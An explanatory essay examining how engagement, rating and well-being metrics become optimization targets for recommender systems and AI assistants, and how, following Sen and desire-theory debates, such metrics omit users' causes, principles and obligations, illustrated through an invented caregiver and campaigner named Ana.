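# Well-being metrics as targets for AI systems, and the causes, principles and obligations they leave out

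## How a metric becomes a target, and how agency differs from well-being

Recommender systems select which posts, videos or products a person sees, and in what order. AI assistants answer questions and carry out tasks in conversation. The companies behind both generally say they want to do their users good. Computers can't measure that good directly, so engineers choose a number to stand in for it. The number may measure engagement, which means recorded behaviour such as clicks, viewing time, replies and return visits. It may instead be a satisfaction rating, which users give by awarding a star or thumbs-up to an item or answer, or by choosing between two replies. A third option is a subjective well-being score, which comes from a questionnaire about a person's feelings, satisfaction with life or sense that what they do is worthwhile. Some companies have also tried "time well spent" measures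 to try to distinguish the hours people value from the hours they regret.

Any such number is a metric, a measured quantity that people use in place of the thing they want. Critics often object that these metrics measure well-being badly. Viewing time, for example, can include hours that viewers regret. But even a metric that perfectly tracked how well each user's own life was going would leave out much of what users care about, because people also want things that have little to do with how their own lives go.

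Ana, an invented user, looks after her father, who has dementia, at home. She also campaigns against a landfill that a waste company wants to open outside her town. She will not lie to her father, even to calm him. When he asks in the evening what time his wife will be back, Ana does not tell him "soon", because her mother died six years ago. Her evenings would be easier if she gave up any of these commitments. She uses a video app and an AI assistant, and the companies that run them measure how well they serve her.

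### From a recorded signal to a target

At ten o'clock, with her father asleep, Ana opens the video app. She watches a clip about baking bread to the end, then scrolls past a report on the county's waste plan after four seconds because she read the plan last week. The app logs how long she watched each one. This log is the signal, which so far is only a record of her viewing.

Engineers then train a model to predict the signal. The model uses what the company knows about Ana and a clip to estimate, for example, the probability that she will watch to the end. Training adjusts the model to reduce the difference between its predictions and what users did. A well-trained model predicts that people like Ana will skip reports on waste policy, but it cannot learn why she skips them because the log doesn't record her reason.

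The forecast starts to steer things when it sets the order of the feed. The next time Ana opens the app, the system computes a score for each candidate clip and puts the highest scores at the top. A typical score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × expected viewing time + w₃ × P(reply) + …

Each P is a predicted probability. The company sets the weights, and so decides how many seconds of viewing one reply is worth. If a clip helps Ana in a way that changes none of these terms, that help has a weight of zero, though nobody decided that it should.

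The training signal for an assistant is often a comparison, in which a person reads two replies to the same request and picks the better one. Engineers use many such choices to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any reply a score r. In the standard form, the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any difference into a probability. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives about 88 per cent. The engineers then adjust the assistant over many rounds so that its replies earn a higher r, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. The training therefore rewards a prediction of which replies a reader would prefer. That reader may never have cared for anyone with dementia, and Ana's father, whom the reply may affect most, does not rate any replies.

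The last stage is deciding what to release. A company with two versions of its product gives each one to a random group of users and compares the averages. If it then releases the version with more viewing time or more thumbs-ups to everybody, the metric has shaped the product even if no engineer trained anything on it. Questionnaire answers are too slow and too sparse to order a feed from minute to minute, but a company can use them to choose among twenty versions. A metric becomes a target once people train, rank or select systems to raise it, so a number that looks like a harmless report on a dashboard may already be a target.

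### Well-being and agency, achievement and freedom

Welfare economists ran into the trouble with such numbers decades before ranked feeds existed. One school inferred well-being directly from choice, reasoning that if a person picks x when she could have had y, x must be better for her. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected in *The Standard of Living*, two lectures he gave at Cambridge in March 1985, that this confuses choosing with benefiting. What people choose depends on their motives, which in his examples include national pride, the glory of a football team and the benefit of a great-aunt. A person who donates to Oxfam for famine relief may get no benefit from it.

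Sen didn't think feelings could measure well-being either. He imagined someone "poor, exploited, overworked, and ill" whom religion or propaganda has taught to be content, and asked whether anyone could believe that this person is doing well. So a number can fail as a measure of well-being. Sen also argued that well-being is only one of the things worth knowing about a person, and this point matters more for Ana.

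Sen's *Well-being, Agency and Freedom* (1985), the published version of his Dewey Lectures, distinguishes a person's well-being from her agency. Her well-being is how well her own life goes. Her agency covers everything she values and sets out to bring about. The philosopher Ann Cudd, in *Commitment as Motivation*, quotes Sen's phrase for it, "the moral power to have a conception of the good". A person normally values her own well-being, but it is seldom the only thing she values. Sen's summary of the lectures says that neither aspect can subsume the other. If someone fights successfully for a cause and dies for it, that may be a great achievement of agency, but it is plainly not a comparable achievement of well-being. The example shows why Sen used two terms, though philosophers dispute whether success in a cause also makes a person's own life go better.

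He combined this distinction with another, between what a person achieves and what she is free to achieve. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, pointed out that standard consumer theory leaves out this difference. Under that theory, a shopper's range of options is worth only as much as the option she chooses. If the shop removed every other option, she would be as well off as before by this measure, although she would have no choice. Anyone who thinks she would have lost something needs to account for freedom separately. Together, the two distinctions give four categories, which course notes from Pomona College lay out as a grid. The grid below applies them to Ana.

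| | Well-being | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| **Achievement** | How well Ana's life is in fact going: her health, sleep, company, enjoyment | How far the things she values have come about: her father cared for, the landfill stopped, no lies told |
| **Freedom** | How good a life she is able to choose for herself | What she is able to bring about for the sake of anything she values |

The word "agency" can mislead here. According to the Pomona notes, the right-hand column covers only what comes about through a person's own choices. Sen's definition is broader on this point. Douglas Hicks (2004), in *Inequalities, Agency, and Well-being*, quotes Sen's definition of agency freedom as what a person is free to do and achieve for whatever goals or values she regards as important, and adds that agency achievement is the actual attainment of those ends. On that reading, if the waste company goes bankrupt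 and the landfill never opens, that counts as agency achievement for Ana, even though her leaflets had nothing to do with it.

Agency freedom can rise while well-being and well-being freedom fall. Suppose a man falls through the ice on a lake, and compare two cases. In the first, Ana is ten miles away and hears about it on the news. In the second, she is on the shore with a rope in her car and nobody else in sight. Her agency freedom is greater on the shore because she can save him, which she wants very much to be able to do. Her well-being is very likely lower, since she may get hypothermia if she goes out on the ice and will think about him for years if she walks on. Her well-being freedom is also smaller, because she can no longer choose an untroubled walk. An adviser who cared only about Ana's well-being would have kept her away from the lake, but she might well say afterwards that she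 was glad to have been there because the man is alive.

### Sympathy and commitment

Defenders of well-being metrics can fairly point out that much of what people do for others makes them feel better too. Ana is miserable when her father is frightened and relieved when he settles. If all her care affected her feelings in this way, a good enough measure of her own well-being would capture most of it.

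Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, had already distinguished sympathy from commitment. Sympathy is "the case in which concern for others directly affects one's own welfare" (quoted by Cudd). Commitment is acting on a reason other than one's own welfare. It "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare" (quoted in *Commitment, Identity, and Collective Intentionality*), because a person may choose an act that she believes will leave her worse off than another available act.

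Cudd shows where sympathy and commitment each depart from the textbook picture of a self-interested person. That picture includes the assumptions, among others, that a person's welfare depends only on what she herself consumes and that her goal is to make her own welfare as great as possible. Sympathy contradicts only the assumption about consumption. Ana's welfare depends on her father's mood, but she could still be soothing him to feel better herself. This is why Sen could call actions based on sympathy egoistic, a description Mark Peacock examines in a paper on the concept. Commitment contradicts the assumption about the person's goal.

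Sen took the effects of sympathy seriously. In *The Standard of Living* he cites an edict of the Indian emperor Asoka, from the third century BC, which says that a misfortune befalling a person's friends and relations is an injury to her too, even if she is well provided for. Any account of her well-being should include that injury. In a footnote to the same lectures, Sen said he was using the distinction between sympathy and commitment slightly differently than he had in 1977. He had been concerned with motives then, but now he sorted actions mainly by their effects. If helping leaves the helper better off on balance, the act counts as sympathy, whether or not that was why she did it, and if she decides to help although it brings her no net benefit, it counts as commitment. The later version is more useful for judging metrics, because a number computed from how a person feels does not reflect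 her reasons for acting.

Cudd rejects the sceptical view that commitment is just long-term self-interest, and that people keep promises because they benefit from a reputation for doing so. She argues that this does not fit how such choices feel from the inside, and that once economists allow talk of mental states at all, theory gives them no reason to insist on reducing commitment to self-interest. Her first argument seems weaker, since people often misjudge their own motives. Cases in which keeping a promise cannot help someone's reputation are better evidence. Ana's is one, because her father will not remember tomorrow what she told him tonight and nobody else is in the room.

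### Causes, principles and obligations

An agency goal is anything a person has reason to pursue, whether or not it makes her own life better. Ana's three agency goals differ in where one would have to look to see whether she has achieved them.

The landfill is a cause, an agency goal whose success depends on the state of the world. Progress on it shows in the planning file and at the site, not in Ana's mood or the hours she put in.

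Ana's refusal to lie is a principle, a limit that a person sets on how she will act. The outcome of an evening may not show whether she kept to it. Her father may be asleep by nine because she talked with him about her mother until he grew calm, or because she told him that her mother was on her way. Only the first is acceptable to Ana. Cudd retells Sen's example of how such principles can confuse anyone who infers preferences from behaviour. Someone picking fruit from a shared basket likes mangoes better than apples. She takes a mango while there are several, but takes an apple when only one mango is left, so as not to be greedy. An observer who records only her picks will conclude that she prefers mangoes to apples and also apples to mangoes, because the record leaves out her rule about how to take fruit in company.

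Principles also fit awkwardly in a list of goals. Honesty is not something Ana sets out each day to achieve. Many principles are probably like what Cudd calls tacit commitments, which regulate a person's behaviour without her ever making them conscious or explicit. If someone asked Ana what she wants to get done this month, she would mention the planning hearing but probably not honesty.

Ana's care for her father is an obligation, something she owes to a particular person. Unlike with a cause, it matters who does the caring and for whom. If Ana neglected her father and paid for the care of two strangers, there might be more care in the world, but she would not have done what she owes him. Sen noted in the Dewey Lectures, in a passage that Cudd quotes, that fulfilling obligations may lower a person's well-being. He added that even when it raises her well-being, the importance of her agency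 is separate from that effect.

Agency goals are not necessarily admirable. Sen counted loyalty to a class, a community or an occupational group as a commitment, and Cudd stresses that the group's cause may or may not be good. Someone in Ana's town is surely campaigning for the landfill. Showing that a metric leaves out a goal does not show that a system ought to promote it.

### The invariance test

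The Dewey Lectures also offer a way to check what a metric leaves out. Sen examined moral views by asking which kinds of information each one admits. Someone who judges situations only by how much pleasure they contain must judge two situations alike whenever the pleasures match, even if one of them involves a broken promise. Sen expressed these limits on information as invariance requirements, which are conditions under which the judgement must stay the same.

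The step from moral views to metrics is short. Let x and y be two complete outcomes, including all the facts that nobody recorded. Let I(x) be the part of x that reaches the metric: the clicks, the ratings, the answers on the questionnaire. Whatever formula f the engineers use, the score depends on that part alone:

m(x) = f(I(x))

Now suppose that x and y differ only in whether one of Ana's goals was fulfilled, and that this difference lies outside I. Then I(x) = I(y), so m(x) = m(y). Under the invariance test, a metric cannot capture a goal if it must give the same score to two outcomes that differ only in whether that goal was fulfilled.

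Better engineering can fix ties caused by noisy measurement or a crude formula, but two outcomes that differ only in something missing from I must still score the same. Better engineering improves f, and more users supply more records of the kinds already in I. If the county's decision on the landfill is missing from I, neither will add it. Sen's shopper is another example. Her chosen basket is in I but the rest of the shop is not, so she can lose every alternative without her score changing.

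In real life, of course, goals do not come about in isolation. If the landfill plan collapses, Ana will probably hear of it and be delighted, and her delight may well show up in what she clicks or how she answers a survey. It helps to write s for Ana's own state, meaning her feelings and comfort, and to take a metric that depends on that state alone and rises as it improves. When a goal comes about, the change in the score is then roughly

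Δm ≈ f′(s) × Δs

where f′(s), a positive number, is how strongly the score responds to her state. The goal itself is nowhere in the formula. All that counts is Δs, what its coming about does to her, and that can be zero, positive or negative.

If it is zero, the metric does not register the goal. The waste company withdraws its application in a month when Ana's father is ill and she has stopped reading the local news. Her score does not change, even though the outcome she worked toward for three years has happened.

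If it is positive, the metric reflects the goal weakly, through her feelings. When she hears the news, she is elated for a week, and the number rises and then falls again. A false rumour would have had the same effect. The size of the rise depends on how excitable Ana is and how well she has been sleeping, and it has no fixed relation to how much the landfill matters to her or to anyone else. Sen made the corresponding point about failure in *The Standard of Living*. He granted that disappointment and frustration can lower a person's well-being whatever she was aiming at. But she was not aiming to avoid disappointment, so the hurt is a poor measure of what she has lost.

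If it is negative, the metric counts the goal against her. On a bad night Ana gets up four times because her father is calling. She has done what she owes him, but the next morning every number that depends on her being rested and cheerful is lower than if she had put in earplugs. Guilt about staying in bed would narrow the gap. If she would have felt so guilty that getting up left her no worse off, the metric would no longer count the night against her. If getting up left her better off on balance, her care would be sympathy in Sen's 1985 sense.

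If we sort acts by their effects, as he did there, commitment is what remains when an act brings the person no net benefit. By definition, then, a metric that includes only the user's own state can reflect sympathy weakly, but it either leaves commitment out or counts it against her. Measuring her state more accurately will not help, because she was prepared to let it worsen. A metric that includes something else, such as her considered verdict on an answer, may do better, but one has to check case by case. The same goal can also affect the score differently over time. During the campaign against the landfill, hearings and quarrels with neighbours make Ana less comfortable and lower her score. Winning raises it for a while. In twenty years, when she has moved away and the field still has no landfill, the goal will make no difference to her score.

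## Whether success in a person's causes is part of her well-being

Ana wants the county to refuse the landfill. On one influential theory of well-being, that desire is enough to make a refusal good for her. Chris Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* gives the simplest form of the theory, that it is good in itself for people to get what they want and bad in itself for them not to. Most defenders add that fulfilling a stronger desire benefits a person more. Ana has wanted few things as much as this, so on this theory her life goes better if the county turns the waste company down, and success in her cause is part of her well-being.

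If that is right, Sen's separation of agency from well-being is hard to maintain, since both would consist largely in getting what one wants. The complaint against well-being metrics would also change, because a metric that left out the landfill would be a poor measure of Ana's well-being, rather than a good measure of only one of the things she cares about.

Derek Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984) compares the desire theory with two others. Hedonists hold that the best life for a person is the happiest one. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge or being a good parent, are good for people whether or not they want them. Much of the desire theory's appeal comes from a weakness in hedonism. Suppose you strongly want people not to deceive you, but they do it so well that you never suspect it. Your experiences are the same as if they had been honest,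 so a hedonist has to conclude that you have lost nothing. A desire theorist can disagree, because you wanted honesty and did not get it. Ana likewise wants there to be no landfill, not merely to believe that there is none.

Sen did not accept the desire theory. In *The Standard of Living* he pointed out that "because I desire it" is an odd reason to give for valuing something, since people usually desire things because they value them. He also thought desires as unreliable a guide as contentment, because people who have had little learn not to want much. But this second argument is about people who want too little, so it doesn't show that Ana's wish, which she has had three years to think over, falls outside her well-being.

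### The stranger on the train and the father of four

Parfit rejected the unrestricted desire theory, which holds that a person's life goes better whenever one of her desires is fulfilled. He imagined that you meet a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, feel for him, and strongly want him to recover. You never meet him again, and when he later recovers, you don't find out. The unrestricted theory implies that his recovery makes your life go better, which Parfit thought implausible.

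Philosophers know the case as the stranger on the train. *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”* (Heathwood 2020) notes that the train appears only in an earlier part of Parfit's book, where Parfit used the case to show that a person can want something to happen even if she later stops wanting it. Heathwood also quotes James Griffin's more general statement of the problem, that people desire such a wide range of things that many of them cannot plausibly affect their own well-being. According to Heathwood, no solution is generally accepted.

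The stranger is an easier case than Ana. Your wish for his recovery came out of one conversation, and you did nothing about it, while Ana has spent three years of evenings on the landfill campaign. Someone could agree with Parfit about the stranger and still think that Ana's life goes better if she wins, so the example only shows that some wishes don't count toward well-being.

Mark Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, raised another objection to the theory that a person's self-interest is whatever she most wants, all things considered, when she has full information. An act is self-sacrifice only if the person does it voluntarily, knows what she will lose by it, and ends up worse off than she could have been. But if she acts voluntarily, she is doing what she most wants to do, and if she also knows the facts, the theory implies that the act is in her self-interest.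 On this theory, then, no act could meet all three conditions.

Overvold's example is a father who wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college, and whose only asset is a large life insurance policy. He takes his own life so that the insurance will pay. The sons graduate and live happily. It seems absurd to say that the father did what was best for himself. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, lists the philosophers whom the argument persuaded, including Richard Brandt, who had once defended the kind of theory Overvold was attacking. Sen had made a similar charge in 1977, accusing the desire theory of "definitional egoism".

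Ana might object that she doesn't want to get out of bed when her father calls at three in the morning, and gets up because she has to. Overvold anticipated this objection and used "want" broadly enough to cover any motive, including a sense of duty. In that sense she does want to get up, and a theory that ties well-being to such wants makes every duty she performs good for her.

Heathwood argues that a desire theory can allow for self-sacrifice without excluding any desires. The theory Overvold criticizes ranks possible lives by which one the person prefers. Heathwood would instead count the desires fulfilled within each life and subtract those that aren't. The father prefers the short life in which his sons go to college. But the long life would have been satisfying, with spells of guilt that he would have learned to overcome, and it may well contain more fulfilled desires. If so, the long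 life was better for him, and choosing the short one was a self-sacrifice.

Suppose Ana's wish that the landfill not open has a strength of 40. Three years of campaigning would frustrate her wishes for sleep, free evenings and peace with the neighbours, which have a combined strength of 60. If she stays at home, she satisfies those wishes, but the landfill opens.

campaign and win: 40 − 60 = −20

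stay at home: 60 − 40 = +20

Staying at home would be 40 points better for her. If she prefers to campaign anyway, she makes a real sacrifice, even though winning benefits her. So Overvold's argument proves at most that the life a person prefers overall may not be the one that is best for her. It doesn't prove that success in her causes is no part of her well-being.

But adding up fulfilled desires has its own problem. Parfit imagined someone injecting you with an addictive drug that is neither pleasant nor painful. You then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, which you always have at hand. Over the years, thousands of these fulfilled desires outweigh your milder wish not to be an addict, so the total implies that the injection improved your life. An app that gave people a craving to check it each morning, and then met the craving, would also score well by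 this method.

Parfit's remedy was to count only a person's preferences about her life, or some part of it, as a whole. But the father's preference for the shorter life is also about his life as a whole, and if it determines what is best for him, Overvold's problem returns. So a desire theorist seems to have to either accept what the theory implies about Parfit's addict or exclude some desires.

Heathwood himself describes an offer that is a problem for sums of this kind. A billionaire will move you to a city you don't like, with friends and a career you don't want, and give you a pill that gradually makes you want all of them. More of your desires will be satisfied there than if you stay. Heathwood suspects that few people with a decent life would even consider it. If Ana took the pill, she would stop minding about the landfill. That is no reason for her to take it, since she wants the landfill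 not to open, and accepting the offer wouldn't stop it from opening.

### Which wishes count

Parfit's Success Theory counts only desires about one's own life. In his example, an exile who can't communicate with his children wants their lives to go well. If an avalanche kills one of them and he never learns of it, his own life is no worse on this theory, because his wish was about the child's life. Rephrasing the wish as one about himself, as a wish to live the life of someone whose children do well, doesn't change this. The child's death would change the exile's life only in the sense in which, Parfit wrote, a man who cuts his cheek while shaving changes Confucius, by making it true that Confucius lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut.

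But suppose the exile had tried to give his children a good start, and the education he chose leaves one of them unemployable. Parfit held that failing at something he set out to do with his own life is bad for him, even if he never knows. Ana is more like this parent than the passenger on the train, because whether the landfill opens affects whether three years of her own work succeeded.

Overvold counts a desire toward a person's well-being only if the desired outcome logically could not occur at a given time unless the person existed at that time. Ana's desire to enjoy a quiet Sunday counts because she has to exist to enjoy it, but her desire for the county to refuse a landfill does not, since the county could refuse it even if she had never been born. If the refusal makes her happy, her happiness counts, but the refusal itself does not. The test also excludes the sons' education from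 the father's self-interest, so what he gives up for it can count as self-sacrifice.

The two theories disagree about whether events after a person's death can affect her well-being. Parfit thought that if the exile's mistakes ruin his children's lives only after he has died, he still had a worse life. He reasoned that if it makes no difference that the living exile never finds out, it can make no difference that death prevents him from finding out. Under Overvold's test, nothing that happens after a person's death can count, and Heathwood notes that Overvold wanted this result.

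Both restrictions exclude things that seem to matter. Heathwood gives the example of a fan who, tonight, most wants her team to win. If it does, it would be odd to deny that the night went well for her in at least this respect, yet the match is not an event in her own life and could have taken place without her. The example is less decisive than it looks, because the fan presumably also enjoys the win, and it is hard to ignore that enjoyment when judging how well her night went. In *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice*, Brandt (1991) called Overvold's proposal "ingenious" but "a bit counterintuitive". By then he rejected the desire theory altogether.

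Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well‐Being?*, distinguishes two senses of "want" to identify the desires that bear on well-being. In the behavioural sense, a person wants whatever she is disposed to try to get, while in a more robust sense she wants what genuinely attracts her. If only attraction matters for well-being, Overvold can no longer infer "she got what was good for her" from "she did it voluntarily". Ana may well be attracted to the thought of the field as it is now, but she gets up at three in the morning without being at all attracted to doing so. On this view, her cause could be part of her well-being while her obligation was not. A record of what she does would not distinguish the two, since she acts on both.

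### Worthwhile goals and personal values

Desire theories also have trouble with desires for worthless or cruel things. Parfit borrowed John Rawls's example of a man who could do important work in applied mathematics but would rather count the blades of grass on lawns. He added the example of someone who most wants to cause as much pain as he can without being detected. If getting what they most want is best for people, then counting grass is best for the first man and causing pain is best for the second.

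Joseph Raz avoided this result in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) by holding that success in worthwhile goals is a large part of a person's well-being, even if those goals entirely concern other people. So if keeping the landfill out is worth doing, Ana's life goes better when she succeeds. But if the county has to put its waste somewhere and this is the safest site, she may have spent three years on something not worth doing, and winning would do little for her. Ana may be equally devoted in either case, so one would have to study the site and the alternatives to find out which is true.

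In *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* (2018), Valerie Tiberius argues roughly that a person's life goes well to the extent that she fulfils, over time, a set of her own values that suit her and fit together. This view may be the hardest to reconcile with Sen's distinction, because it can count all three of Ana's agency goals (the landfill, her honesty and her care for her father) as part of her well-being. How much each goal adds to her well-being also depends on the others. If she could win on the landfill only by leaving her father alone every evening, the victory might lower her well-being overall.

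In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argued that the idea of well-being plays little part in a person's own deliberation, and he doubted that its boundary matters much to her. This seems true of Ana. She goes to the planning hearing because of what the landfill would do to the town, and she wouldn't change her plans if she learned that winning would also be good for her.

The boundary of Ana's well-being matters more to anyone who wants to benefit her. A friend could bring her dinner or spend the evening handing out leaflets for her cause. If the friend's aim is to make Ana's own life go better, the friend needs to know whether handing out leaflets can do that. A company that says it wants to improve its users' well-being faces much the same question.

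### Nussbaum's case for dropping the distinction

Martha Nussbaum, who developed the capability approach alongside Sen, thinks he would have done better not to separate well-being from agency. The approach judges how people are doing by their functionings (what they do and are, such as being well nourished) and their capabilities (their freedoms to achieve such functionings). Keleher (2014), in *Sen and Nussbaum*, reports two reasons that Nussbaum gave in 2000. She doubted that the distinction adds clarity, since capabilities and functionings already capture everything important in it. She also feared that the word "well-being", with its utilitarian history, would suggest a passive state of satisfaction, as if only agency involved activity. By 2011 she was more critical, and Wells (2013), in *Reasoning about Development*, quotes her describing the distinction as "puzzling" and a "vestige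 of utilitarianism".

Nussbaum's simpler scheme does cover Ana's case. Her freedom to fight the landfill is a capability, and the campaign she freely chooses to run is a functioning. Nussbaum's list of central capabilities includes affiliation, which Keleher reads as including work with others towards goals beyond one's own advantage.

Keleher answers that the two philosophers agree on fundamentals and differ in style and emphasis. She doesn't take a side on whether to keep the distinction, but she notes that either choice requires explanation. People who use Sen's terms have to keep repeating that well-being is not passive, while those who follow Nussbaum may have to add that only some capabilities improve the life of the person who has them. That addition brings back much of what Sen wanted the distinction for. Anyone judging a metric also needs the distinction, to ask whether a rising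 score means that Ana is doing better or that she is getting what she set out to achieve.

Wells thinks much of the puzzlement comes from treating well-being and agency as separate compartments. He reads them as two ways of looking at the same person, as someone who receives benefits and as someone who acts and judges, and they can overlap. His example is Gandhi's 1932 fast against untouchability. Gandhi was free to be well nourished but chose not to eat, so his actual nourishment was low. He was also free to put a moral concern ahead of his own health, and he achieved, among other things, a short-lived rapprochement with his rival B. R. Ambedkar. An assessment that covered only his nourishment or only the politics would leave out something relevant.

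If Wells is right, Sen needs only the claim that knowing how well someone's life is going doesn't tell you whether she achieved what she set out to do. This is weaker than the claim that causes lie wholly outside well-being, and it holds even if the outcome of Ana's landfill campaign is part of her well-being. Her total well-being could be the same in a year when she wins the campaign but loses her health as in a year when she loses the campaign but stays healthy.

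### A success that Ana never hears about

Suppose that after three years of campaigning, Ana moves with her father to her brother's town, six hundred miles away, and stops following the county's news. A year later the county refuses the landfill because of groundwater objections she had filed, but nobody tells her. In a second version, the waste company instead goes bankrupt after a bad investment abroad, unrelated to anyone's campaign, and again nobody tells her. The theories differ on whether either event makes her life go better.

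| Theory of well-being | The county refuses because of her objections | The company goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | No, her experiences are the same | No |
| Unrestricted desire theory | Yes | Yes |
| Success Theory | Yes, if she wanted her own campaign to succeed | Probably not |
| Desires that require her existence | Only through a wish to stop the landfill herself | No |
| Objective list | Only if the list includes achievement | No, though the campaigning may have been good for her |
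| Success in worthwhile goals | Yes, if the cause is worthwhile | Doubtful, since her efforts did not bring it about |
| Fulfilment of her values | Yes, if this value suits her and fits with the rest | Depends on whether she values the field or her part in saving it |

Whether her goal is met in both versions depends on how we describe it. The goal that there be no landfill is met in both, but the goal that she stop the landfill is met only when the county acts on her objections.

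Agency raises the same question. On Sen's broad definition of agency achievement, Ana succeeds in both versions. Keleher thinks this definition is mistaken. If Alex wants a chocolate cake and Bailey accidentally bakes one by using the wrong mix, Alex has a cake but has not achieved anything. By Keleher's standard, the bankruptcy fulfils Ana's goal but is not an achievement of Ana's agency.

Keleher allows for an intermediate case, which Sen calls effective freedom, in which other people bring about what a person wants because she wants it. If the county refused the landfill because residents like Ana opposed it, the refusal would count even if she had never filed an objection. Keleher's standard fits the ordinary meaning of "achievement" better. But someone who cares about a field may care very little about who saved it, and Ana might welcome the bankruptcy just as much.

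These disagreements don't change the data a metric uses. In her brother's town, Ana watches the same clips, gives the same thumbs-ups and answers the same questionnaires as she would if the landfill had opened. By the invariance test, a score computed from those records cannot reflect either event. The score leaves out part of Ana's well-being in both versions on the unrestricted desire theory, and only when her objections decide the matter on the Success Theory. On hedonism, a perfect measure of her experiences would capture all of her well-being, but not the outcome she campaigned for. A company that adopts a theory of well-being broad enough to include its users' causes will still get the same score if it builds its metric only from what they do and report.

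A defender of these metrics could answer that people rarely succeed without hearing about it, since those who work for something for three years usually find out how it ended. That is probably true in a small town, but it is less likely for someone who gives money for famine relief in another country or plants trees that will take eighty years to grow. A company could ask Ana in its survey whether her campaign succeeded, but she would answer that, as far as she knows, it had not.

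## Engagement and "time well spent"

Companies that run feeds rarely ask Ana anything. As with the video app, they predict what she will do next, multiply each prediction by a weight they have chosen, and add up the results. They give a negative weight to actions that suggest annoyance, such as hiding a post.

According to NYU CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, Twitter (now X) based these predictions on a post's author and text, the author's network, the first reactions and thousands of other signals. As reactions accumulated, they outweighed all the other signals, so the people who happened to see a post in its first minutes had a large effect on who saw it later.

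Suppose a social network has two posts to show Ana. One is the county's notice of the landfill hearing, with the deadline for objections. The other is a video of two neighbours shouting at each other at the last meeting. The weights and probabilities in this example are invented.

| Action | Weight | Probability for the hearing notice | Probability for the shouting match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
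| Share | 10 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Reply | 15 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Hide | −50 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

hearing notice: 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.40

shouting match: 0.05 + 0.30 + 1.20 − 0.50 = 1.05

The shouting match ranks first almost entirely because Ana is likely to reply to it. If the company lowered the weight of a reply from 15 to 1, the notice would score 0.26 and the shouting match −0.07, so the order would reverse without the company having learned anything new about Ana.

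If she misses the notice, she may also miss the deadline, but the table has no row for that. Engineers could add a row for clicks on the link to the county's objection form, but someone who clicks may not file an objection, and an objection may not lead to a refusal.

### What campaigning and caring leave in the log

On Tuesday evening Ana spends an hour in the residents' group, reading what people with wells have written about their water. She takes notes on paper for her objection and replies to four neighbours to ask when the events they described took place. On Thursday she spends an hour there reading insults about herself, and writes four replies that she regrets the next morning. A log of minutes, posts opened and replies sent can be the same for both evenings.

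The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen had a milder version of this problem, according to 99% Invisible's *The Score*. His screen time rose sharply one week because he was reading two translations of Kant on his iPad, which recorded only how long he used it.

Real logs contain more than the minutes spent. A company could run Ana's replies through a language model and find that Thursday's were angry. But anger isn't a reliable sign of wasted time, since an angry reply may bring a neighbour to the hearing. To tell which hour helped the campaign, the company would need a record of what each hour was for, and it doesn't have the notes Ana keeps at home.

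Her care for her father appears in the app's log mostly as time she doesn't spend on the app. When he calls for her at twenty past nine, she puts her phone down eight seconds into a clip about roof repairs. The log then contains a short session and an abandoned clip, so a model trained on it will predict that she is slightly less interested in roof repairs. If a new version of the app held her attention for another ten minutes while he called, the company would count that as an improvement.

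### Impulsive and considered preferences

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains why a company can't even infer from long sessions that Ana is enjoying herself. It compares the company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. To isolate this problem, the paper assumes a company that wants only to benefit its users and can see only what they do.

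In their model, an impulsive self and a considered self share control of each user. With probability p, a clip appeals to the impulsive self and the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay. While it is still interested, the considered self gains v̄ from an average clip, and after each clip it remains interested with probability q. For every clip, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever she would otherwise be doing.

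The considered self wants 1/(1 − q) clips on average. Once it has had enough, it can't necessarily leave, because the impulsive self may keep going, and this adds p/(1 − p) clips on average. These extra clips bring no benefit but still cost W each. For a user who opens the app, the averages are

clips watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Take v̄ = 2 and W = 1 for two feeds. In the first, q = 0.9 and p = 0, so Ana wants ten clips, watches ten and gains 10. In the second, q = 5/6 and p = 0.8, so she wants six clips but watches four more, gaining 6 and losing 4 for a net gain of 2. Both sessions average ten clips, but the first feed is worth five times as much to her.

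Suppose the company starts from a feed with q = 5/6 and p = 0, and gradually raises p by selecting clips that are harder to stop watching. Ana's average session grows from six clips towards twelve, while her net benefit falls from 6 towards 0. Just past twelve clips, her considered self foresees a loss and stops opening the app, so engagement drops to zero. A company that took session length as a sign of happiness would think she was getting steadily happier, and would not know why she left. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the feed with the highest engagement leaves the user with no net benefit.

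They don't conclude that compelling content is always bad. Clips that are harder to stop watching may also be better, in which case engagement and benefit rise together for a while before they diverge. The problem doesn't depend on greed either. A volunteer's browser plug-in that reordered Ana's feed for her own good would make the same mistakes if it used only her behaviour as evidence.

Kleinberg and colleagues propose remedies that use other evidence. A company can survey people after a session and check whether longer sessions go with better reports. It can suggest a break and count how many people leave, since a user who was staying only on impulse will often go once interrupted. It can also check whether fewer people are opening the app while the remaining users stay longer. Asking people how much of their time they regret is useful too, but they warn against simply minimizing regret,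 because someone who never opens the app has none.

### Whether the considered self has aims for others

The model's algebra allows Ana's considered self to include her aims for other people. The model defines a clip's value only as its value to the user, so a report on groundwater can have a high value if it is useful for her objection, even if it is dull.

Kleinberg and colleagues interpret their model more narrowly than its mathematics requires. They treat what a user wants on reflection as her welfare, and write of making users happy. The model separates what she does from what she wants on reflection, but it has no separate quantity for what is good for her, which Sen distinguished from what she wants on reflection.

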